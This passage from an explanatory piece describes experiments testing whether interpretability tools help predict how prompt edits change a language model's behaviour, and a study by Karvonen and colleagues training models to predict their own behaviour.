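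In the main test, another AI model read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by at most 15. In some runs, the predicting model could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that lists active internal features. None of these improved on its predictions from the transcript alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predicting models from three companies.

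The tools sometimes supplied useful information, but sometimes missed what mattered or misled the predicting model. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. This finding concerns questions about causes, so it does not contradict the success with hidden words. It shows that a describer can provide some information beyond the text and still not help a strong reader of that text.

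Unlike most of the others, this experiment does not require anyone to know the answers in advance. The researchers run the model to find out whether an edit matters, so the labels record the actual outcome regardless of what anyone believed, including the researchers and their AI investigator.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models with these labels. They gave each model one of its own transcripts and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change its behaviour. The models improved substantially on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on an older test in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and ask whether removing it would change the answer. Results were weaker and more mixed when they trained models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour, where no single outcome could settle whether an explanation was right.

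The trained models may have learned to report something about their own internal states, or to predict themselves from the transcript as a skilled observer would. Both would earn the same reward, and Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models are introspecting. A fair test would give an equally capable outside model the same training on the same transcripts, then examine the cases where its answers differ from theirs.
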